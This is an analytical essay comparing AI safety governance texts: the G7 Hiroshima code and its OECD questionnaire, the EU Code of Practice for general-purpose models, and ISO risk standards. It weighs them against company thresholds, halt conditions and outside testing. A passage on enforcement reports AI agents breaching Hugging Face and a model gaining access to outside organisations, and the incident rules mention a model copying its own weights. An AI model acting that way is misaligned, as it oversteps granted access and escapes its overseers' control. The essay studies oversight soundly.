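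Under a prohibition in the preamble, organisations "should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that" undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", among other things. This is far broader than any company's halt condition, but it would be harder to apply because the code doesn't specify which test result would trigger it or who decides that the risks are substantial. The words "in ways that" also allow a developer to continue with the same model in a different way. Action 3 comes closer to a working halt condition. Developers should publish the red-teaming results they used to judge a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which assumes a decision point before release. The code doesn't specify what happens to a model that is judged unfit.

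The G7 wanted tests "at several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle in particular before deployment". The code doesn't specify an interval between checkpoints, so a developer could place them anywhere, though it clearly also applies after release.

The G7 code provides more firmly for external checks than the commitments later made at Seoul, under which a company could comply by explaining that outsiders had no role. Under Action 1, developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". The G7 did not specify how much access or time the testers should have, or whether they could publish their findings, and it gave them no say over release.

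Under Action 5, organisations should disclose a risk management policy, update it regularly and train their staff in it. The policy should set out who is accountable and how the organisation evaluates and mitigates risks, "where feasible" throughout the system's life. A company safety framework would satisfy Action 5, but so would a policy without thresholds or halt conditions.

### From a code to a questionnaire

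The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. Its ministers renewed that promise at Trento in March 2024. The G7 then called on the OECD to work out how to do the monitoring, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched its questionnaire at the Paris summit in February 2025.

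The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Most were open-ended, including how the organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, and whether it uses outside expertise. The OECD asked how often organisations review their security measures and update their public documentation, but not how often they test for dangerous capabilities. It also did not ask what level of capability would trigger extra safeguards or what would make the organisation stop. The closest question on either point was "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?"

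Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may answer the questionnaire if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a related intergovernmental group), or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Participants must answer every question, attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and report again every year. The OECD publishes the reports in full.

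According to the questions and answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". An organisation that reports and commits to the code may appear under a "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

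The OECD's only sanction is to remove an organisation from the list, which it may do if the organisation reports late, gives inaccurate information or has acted in a way "not in line with its submission". It could therefore remove a developer that described a safeguard and then dropped it, but somebody outside the OECD would probably have to discover the lapse, because the OECD does not look for one.

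### The same commitments in two kinds of document

OpenAI and Anthropic had company frameworks when they filed their first OECD reports on 15 April 2025. The table compares each company's policy commitments at the time with what it told the OECD.

| Commitment | Company framework | OECD report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: what triggers safeguards | Help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | A "High" capability score, without a description of the level |
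| OpenAI: what the trigger blocks | Deployment at High, further development at Critical | In substance the same |
| OpenAI: outside testing | "When available and feasible", if a deployment warrants it | Named testers and past examples |
| Anthropic: when tests fall due | At each fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements | A pointer to a web page |
| Anthropic: what a threshold triggers | A required standard of safeguards before going further | A pointer to a web page |

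OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) keeps the if-then structure in a single sentence, but a reader could not use that sentence to tell whether a model is at the High level. OpenAI's answers on risk and governance also do not mention that it may relax safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without them. Its answer on timing, that evaluations take place "at multiple checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", is close to the code's own wording.

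The questionnaire did bring out facts that a company has little reason to put in a policy statement. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers had tested GPT-4o before its launch, with access over several months to versions at different stages of training. It named the testing organisations METR and Apollo and the American and British AI safety institutes as outside assessors. It also disclosed that a joint board with Microsoft reviews some launches. These answers are a useful record of what OpenAI has done, but they do not oblige it to do the same for its next model.

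Besides its answer about High and Critical, OpenAI gave a second answer to the first question, which asks how an organisation classifies risks. The company sorts risks into types, including reputational and compliance risks, and rates them by likelihood and by impact on "users, the public, and OpenAI". A risk above its tolerance calls for "redesign, escalation, or avoidance". This is ordinary corporate risk management, in which threats to the company's reputation and to public safety go through the same process. Only the sentence about the Preparedness Framework links a particular ability to a particular halt.

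Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains much less. Nearly every answer begins "Please see" and names a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices. Anthropic's PDF copy of the hub summarises the Responsible Scaling Policy in a few lines, including "When models reach certain capability thresholds, we will implement additional safeguards". Readers have to follow another link to the policy to find the thresholds.

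Links like these also let the content of a report change after the company has filed it. The hub's page on Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* now discusses compliance with California's Senate Bill 53, which became law months after Anthropic filed. Anyone who follows the 2025 report's links today will read about a policy that Anthropic has rewritten since filing, though the report still carries its original date.

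### What studies of the reports found

The OECD published its own study of 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. In announcing it, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were using increasingly sophisticated methods, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain model behaviour. The OECD had not verified the answers, so the findings show only what companies reported. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire.

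*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is a more critical study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American policy organisations. It draws on the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and interviews with developers, civil society groups and people who had helped to design the questionnaire. Researchers were the largest group among the survey respondents who gave an affiliation, so the survey is a weak guide to what companies think, and the study's reading of the reports is stronger evidence.

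The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, with Microsoft's the longest. OpenAI's had 30 pages and Google's 28. Anthropic's had 10, while that of Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had 14, according to Bogen and colleagues' list. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find a corporate policy in one report and a model's test results in the other.

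Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" They also noted that the developers of the largest models may give less detail than others because they can refer readers to documents they already control, even though these companies face the most scrutiny and have the staff to answer fully.

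### The 2026 round

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. Some questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, which makes it possible to count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD (2026) also separated the roles of model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version when it was launched. By the end of September, 31 had submitted reports, which the OECD published on 2 October. The 31 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and the Paris transport operator RATP. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had also pledged, but neither had a 2026 report on the OECD's public list by 19 November. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the next analysis will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027, so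 both companies still have time to be included.

Some of the early results from the new format concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Governing agentic AI*, written by two OECD staff members and published on 1 December, counts 26 organisations that build or deploy agents. Twenty of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, as well as the model. These results are more informative than anything the first round produced on agents because they show a gap as well as a common practice, though they cover only what organisations chose to report.

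### The invented clause under the code

The G7 code keeps the demand for a test before deployment from the invented clause in the first section, but replaces the fourfold rise in training compute with "several checkpoints". It still covers biological weapons, which the Seoul text does not guarantee, but only as a risk to pay attention to, so "substantial help" to a novice no longer triggers any action. Outside testers may examine the model, but its release does not depend on their confirmation. The code covers protection of the weights in some detail, including limits on access and a programme to detect insider threats, but does not require training to stop if the weights are not protected.

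A version of the clause that matches the G7 code could read: "We should test our models at several checkpoints, in particular before deployment, with the help of independent experts, and pay appropriate attention to biological risks. We should keep model weights in an appropriately secure environment." In its answers to the OECD questionnaire, a company could shorten this to "Yes. Please see our safety framework."

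### Was the generality worth it?

One argument for keeping the code general is that the governments that had to agree to it regulated AI differently. In 2023 the EU was completing a binding AI law, while the United States relied largely on promises from companies. A shared threshold would have forced one side to accept the other's approach or write it into its own rules. The G7 avoided this by stating that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions", and by presenting the code as interim guidance while governments worked on more lasting rules. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) describes the package as the first of its kind agreed by G7 leaders and a promising signal of international alignment. A group of 57 countries has since formed to support the process.

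The code probably leaves out thresholds and pauses because seven governments and the EU all had to accept the text. At least one of those governments already knew about both measures, since Britain included them in a guide on responsible capability scaling that it published in the same month.

A developer that answers every question truthfully cannot fail the questionnaire. It could report that it has no thresholds and no outside testers, and the OECD would still publish the report and list the company. A developer that already has a safety framework can answer by linking to it, as Anthropic did, without changing its practices.

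Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the questionnaire can help an organisation work out who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. For a small company with no published policy, the report may be the first public account of how it handles risk. These benefits go mainly to organisations whose models are unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. The objection that reporting changes nothing is too strong for them, but it largely holds for the few developers at the frontier.

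Bogen and colleagues propose setting minimum expectations for answers and having organisations disclose which parts of their reports outsiders have audited, when, and what the audits found. A scoring system would go further, since a low score would at least be visible. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations, then raised the idea of scoring with first-round participants and heard objections.

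## The EU code of practice of 2025: a voluntary text that keeps most of the detail

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter covers the same topics as company safety frameworks, and it applies only to the most advanced models. A developer can satisfy the OECD by reporting that it has no thresholds, but one that signs this chapter must define thresholds, justify them, and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

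### An optional code for compulsory duties

Signing the code is optional, but the duties behind it are legally binding under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

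The code describes one way to comply with the AI Act. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories gain some legal certainty, as Reuters (2025) noted in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. However, adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

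The code is much more detailed than the G7's, probably partly because it has legal backing and partly because thirteen independent experts drafted it, so no group of governments had to negotiate every sentence. The chairs of the safety chapter described nine months of work and difficult trade-offs in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

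### From a written framework to a decision

The chapter contains ten commitments. The first is to write, follow and update a Safety and Security Framework, which is the code's name for a company safety framework. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker treats the term as one more label for documents such as the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework has to include:

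- the points at which the company will run tests, and why it chose them;
- its criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards it would need at each level;
- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest level it has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks.

The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Within five business days of approval, it gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least once a year, the company reviews the framework and records any cases where it did not follow the framework.

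Next, a signatory identifies risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm, either as a number or in a word such as "moderate".

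The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include tiers based on what the model can do, and the company has to justify how these tiers keep the risk acceptable. It also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or somebody gets round the safeguards.

The company still chooses how much risk is acceptable, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must choose in advance. CSET concludes that the company therefore cannot flexibly adjust its tolerance before a release. This slightly overstates the constraint, because a signatory may update its framework whenever it sees fit, as long as it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office. Under the code, xAI could not have removed the capability thresholds in its draft framework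 without replacing them, but it could have raised them and explained why.

The code's decision rule is stricter than that of the Seoul commitments, which require a company to stop only if mitigations "cannot" keep risks below its thresholds. Under the code, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, "as necessary", withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model before it continues.

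The decision rule also contains no exception for what rivals do. But other companies' models do affect the code's security commitment, which does not require a signatory to protect a model if anyone can already download a more capable one.

### Tests before release and outside evaluators

The company completes the full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". It repeats the assessment when something undermines its earlier conclusions, and normally every six months for its most capable models on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at "appropriate trigger points". These can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. Anthropic's former rule of testing at each fourfold rise in effective compute would qualify, but a much longer interval might also qualify if the company could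 justify it.

The code therefore covers development and internal use, though less firmly than release. A company must continuously assess a model that only its own staff use, and the rule on proceeding applies to that model too. But the code sets no date for a full assessment before internal use begins.

Signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" alongside the companies' own evaluations. Independent evaluators have no financial or operational dependence on the company. They should get, as appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and enough time. The code describes 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

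A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is as safe as an earlier one that qualifies as a reference. A model released before the code came out can qualify without having gone through the code's assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think it unsafe. The second is when the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, in which case it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty.

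The second exception could matter a great deal, because the Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that those few worked without common technical standards. OpenAI's promise to use third parties "when available and feasible" has a similar loophole. The code narrows its own loophole by describing an adequate search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, and by making the company justify the absence of evaluators to the regulator.

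After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further research. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. All twelve company frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' 2025 study scored zero on a promise of this kind.

### Reports to the AI Office

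By the time it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report contains evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let an official check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay.

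The public sees less detail because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information.

Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The G7's code had only encouraged companies to share information about incidents, without deadlines.

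### The operative words and the invented clause

More of the first section's invented clause survives here than under the Seoul or G7 texts.

| Element | Operative words in the code | Effect on the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" that "are measurable" | Biological weapons must stay. The company chooses the type of user and the amount of help, and justifies both |
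| Halt condition | "Will only proceed" if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" | The bar on deployment stays, but the company decides when to lift it. Training must stop if the risk from theft is unacceptable |
| Evaluation timing | "At least before placing the model on the market", plus "appropriate trigger points" | The test before deployment stays. The fourfold interval is one option |
| External check | Independent evaluators "conduct model evaluations", with two exceptions | Outsiders normally test the model and its safeguards, but nobody needs their confirmation |

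A signatory could therefore write: "We will fully assess each model before release and run lighter tests each time training compute rises fourfold. If a model reaches our biological risk tier, we will proceed only once we determine, taking account of outside evaluations, that the remaining risk is acceptable." The main detail lost is outsiders' power to delay a release.

### What the drafters took from companies and what they changed

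The code's if-then structure comes from the company frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows how easily the code and the frameworks can be combined. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the third draft of the code and partly on its own comparison of company policies.

In METR's sample, a model reaches the biological tier if it can give expert-level guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making, acquiring or using a weapon able to kill more than 100 people. Before developing such a model, the company would protect its weights to a specified standard. Before releasing it, the company would verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced chemical and biological abilities. METR stressed that the code does not prescribe this wording. It also warned that scores on the public benchmarks it listed do not clearly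 translate into real-world harm, which is a difficulty because the code asks for measurable tiers. METR (2025) updated the sample for the final text that August.

The drafters made the companies' approach more demanding. A company must defend its thresholds as well as state them, and forecast when it will cross the next one. It must also look for dangers that are not yet on its list, which almost no company in Stelling and colleagues' study had a process for doing. The code's own list of risks is longer than most companies' lists. It includes manipulation, which only two of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, named among their main risks. It also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had demoted three months before the code required companies to cover them.

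The code also covers company management. One way to meet the commitment on responsibilities is to give the job of monitoring risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this part, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

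The code is less demanding about AI that automates AI research than the leading companies' policies are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for this capability, whereas the code treats it as one possible source of loss of control and does not require a separate tier for it.

### The list of risks, from first draft to final text

That treatment of automated research goes back to the drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The text was still far from settled, and the version of the second draft that the European Commission (2025) circulated included a warning that taking up a suggestion "does not guarantee its inclusion in the final Code".

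By March 2025 the compulsory list was down to four risks. The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) presented as simpler and more streamlined, moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made the protection of rights optional, while large developers complained that the drafts went beyond the Act.

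The final text keeps the four compulsory risks, but signatories must now follow a structured process to look for others, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, noted that companies must also develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. But each company decides whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk, and if it is, the company may use other criteria where capability tiers don't suit that risk. Civil society therefore secured a requirement that companies look into these risks, but no guarantee that thresholds would cover them.

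### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. Many of the others are small firms that are unlikely to build models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter affects only a few signatories, possibly including Mistral. Mistral had promised a safety framework at Seoul but had not published one when Stelling and colleagues checked in 2025. If it offers a model in the systemic-risk class, it must now submit a framework to the AI Office.

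Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to another Euronews report (2025). Some of the detail does go further than the Act's wording. For instance, the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not always require an outside evaluator. But a code that only repeated the law would do little to help companies follow it, and Meta remains free to comply in another way.

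xAI signed the safety chapter alone. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", in a statement quoted by Legal60, and described the copyright provisions as an overreach. Its partial signature suggests that capability tiers and outside evaluators were not the main obstacle, at least for xAI. No Chinese company was on the first list, as TechInformed pointed out, although the Act applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU.

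### What signatories did with their own frameworks

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company adapting to the code. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework with a tier for harmful manipulation. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that in July, just before enforcement began, the company explained how its safety and security work matched the code. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, published two months after the code, also covered manipulation. The timing is consistent with the code's influence but doesn't prove it, since Google DeepMind had its own reasons to study persuasion.

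Seven months after the code came out, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction and narrowed its promise to pause. The code still allows it to continue only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic could argue, as it could under the Seoul text, that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models, but it isn't clear whether the AI Office would accept that. A company can also keep a separate compliance document, as OpenAI does, so weakening its main policy does not by itself breach the code.

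Developers that hadn't signed were further behind. That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the practices of eight developers with the code's rules on decision-making and listed frameworks for only five. The other three were the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 10 August, rules followed on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts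 Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, infers that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Office is judging even Meta, which did not sign, against the code.

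The requests cover much the same subjects as the code. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news outlet Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* added that companies that ignore a request face a second one and then a possible fine.

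*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to the European Commission, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents involving loss of control.

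These investigations may show whether the code's promises about development are enforceable. Signatories accepted that they should manage risk throughout development, "before and after a model has been placed on the market". But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers say this exemption covers the companies' internal tests, according to Constantin's article. If the lawyers are right, a signatory could break its promise during internal testing without breaking the law. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts questioning how far the Commission's powers extend, days after Google disclosed a similar incident. The Commission publicly takes a broader view, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* presents the Act's rules as addressing the risk of AI acting outside human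 control.

Even within the Act's reach, the AI Office has to judge companies partly by criteria the companies wrote. Martino Lena (2026) makes this objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, arguing that developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these as decisions. The code already requires them to explain many of these decisions, but the explanations go mainly to the AI Office, so its 36 evaluators may be the only outsiders able to compare one company's tiers with another's.

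### European standards

The AI Act lets companies rely on the code temporarily, until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. The Commission requests such standards from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, and then recognises them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law wherever the standard covers its duties. The code offers less legal assurance, so companies would have good reason to switch.

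So far the standards bodies have concentrated on a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. That work has run late, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A European standard detailed enough to replace the safety chapter therefore seems unlikely soon.

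In the meantime, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards to the extent they cover" the chapter's provisions. If a standard required only a process for assessing risk, signatories could rely on it for the parts of the code about process, but not for the duties to define capability tiers for biological weapons or to bring in outside evaluators.

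## ISO's risk-management standards: from dangerous capabilities to likelihood and severity

The main international standards on risk are older than company safety frameworks. ISO published the current edition of its general standard, ISO 31000, in 2018. ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, came out in February 2023, seven months before Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. People who write new standards usually build on the vocabulary of existing ones, so to include a company's capability threshold, they would probably have to restate it as a risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

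### Five steps, from criteria to treatment

In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the text of ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The process has five main steps:

1. Context and criteria: the organisation decides what the process covers and specifies "the amount and type of risk that it may or may not take". These risk criteria should reflect its values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and the views of people affected.
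2. Identification: it finds and describes its risks, their causes and the gaps in its own knowledge.
3. Analysis: it considers how likely each event is, how serious the consequences would be and how well existing controls work.
4. Evaluation: it compares the results with its criteria and decides whether to act, study the risk further or leave things as they are.
5. Treatment: it chooses a response, then checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it treats the risk again.

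All of this is guidance, which an organisation may decline to follow. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now marks it for revision.

ISO lists seven options for treating risk. One is "deciding not to start or continue with the activity", the nearest equivalent to a halt condition. But the list also includes knowingly accepting the risk and increasing it to pursue an opportunity. If no treatment reduces a risk enough, the organisation should record it and keep it under review. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer in that position must not develop or deploy the model.

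In ISO 31000's terms, the first section's invented clause could read: "We should decide how much risk we accept, analyse the likelihood and consequences of misuse, and treat any risk that exceeds our criteria." This version omits biological weapons, the novice and the fourfold interval because ISO wrote the standard for organisations of every kind. It also omits the outside testers, since the organisation validates the results at its own "appropriate levels". A developer could follow ISO 31000 with all of these details restored as its own criteria, or with much weaker criteria.

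ISO/IEC 23894, published as *Information technology* (2023), restores little of the detail. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and has no AI-specific guidance for three of the eight general principles. Some of its additions are useful, such as the guidance that organisations should allow for the limited data available from AI's short history and consider their own internal use of AI systems. The guidance on internal use would cover an unreleased model, but it sets no fixed date for testing one.

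A third text, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is for people who write standards that deal with safety. It defines risk only in terms of harm, as a combination of the harm's probability and severity, and the level that counts as tolerable depends on "the current values of society". Under ISO 31000, a frontier developer can instead weigh a catastrophe against its own objectives, which may include staying ahead of competitors.

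### How five company frameworks compare

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these texts with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The 23 researchers, led from the University of Oxford, also drew on ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, but left out ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard against which organisations can be certified. Their main findings at each step were as follows.

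| Step | What the standards emphasise | What the company frameworks do |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A stated way to measure consequences and likelihood | Set capability thresholds, mostly in words and with few reasons |
| Identification | A procedure for finding risks | Usually start from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysis | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of the level of risk | Rely mainly on tests of the model |
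| Evaluation | Comparison with the criteria, before and after safeguards | Compare results with thresholds, often with a decision attached |
| Treatment | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk | List specific safeguards, with little on how the company will apply them |

The frameworks are weakest at explaining why each threshold sits where it does. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations when it said it had modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. That explains why there are levels, but not why a particular capability belongs to one level rather than the next. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the same tier in two fields, such as cybersecurity and biology, represents the same amount of risk.

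Most of the five frameworks also don't explicitly define risk. OpenAI's is clearer than most because it refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. To be in scope, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Because risks must be measurable, a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure could fall outside the policy. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should record such gaps in its knowledge as part of identifying risks.

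The frameworks' biggest gap is that they rarely explain how a test score, such as a hypothetical 70% on a test of laboratory knowledge, changes the probability of an attack or the number of people it might kill. They also rarely explain how to combine scores that suggest different levels of risk.

The standards contain no capability thresholds, and the general ones rarely include anything like the early-warning triggers that some developers use to decide when to test more deeply. Microsoft, for instance, first looks for leading indicators of a dangerous ability and runs a fuller assessment only if it finds them, which saves effort when a model could be dangerous in many fields. Ziosi and colleagues also found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover channels for reporting serious incidents, and that risk-management standards rarely include third-party testing.

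The comparison covers published documents, and its researchers acknowledge that companies may do more internally. Some details are out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. But the central criticism still applies, because the newer thresholds described in the first section contain no probabilities of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes company frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but not fully aligned with international standards.

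### Two meanings of "evaluation"

AI developers call a test of what a model can do an "evaluation", but in ISO's standards "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of a risk analysis with the risk criteria. A model evaluation is therefore part of risk analysis, the step before risk evaluation.

Confusion over the word "evaluate" could unintentionally weaken a standard. Suppose a draft contained this invented requirement: "The organisation shall evaluate AI risks before deployment." An engineer at an AI company might read this as a requirement to test the model. An auditor trained on ISO standards might look only for a record that managers had compared an existing analysis with the company's criteria, which they could do without running new tests. Conversely, a developer that ran fifty tests but never compared the results with a criterion would not have evaluated risk in ISO's sense.

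### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical risk criterion. American rules require catastrophic system failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, to be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts this at about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

At a limit of one such failure per billion flight hours, an aircraft that flew day and night would have one on average once in about 114,000 years. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours, and the limit would allow an average of 0.09 failures in that time. This fits the FAA's aim that the failure should not occur in the whole life of an aircraft type.

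The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. If an aircraft had 100 independent kinds, each exactly at the limit, one of them would occur about once in 1,140 years of continuous flight. The FAA allows a higher probability for less severe failures.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites similar limits for nuclear power in Britain, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. It also notes that the regulator sets the limit in American aviation, whereas each AI developer sets its own thresholds.

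### Putting numbers on a biological threshold

The invented clause blocks deployment if a model "gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon". This describes a capability, so to assess the risk, someone must also estimate how many people would try, how often they would get past the safeguards and how many people would die. All the values in this table are invented.

| Input | Invented value | Available evidence |
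|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts by novices each year | 10 | Very little |
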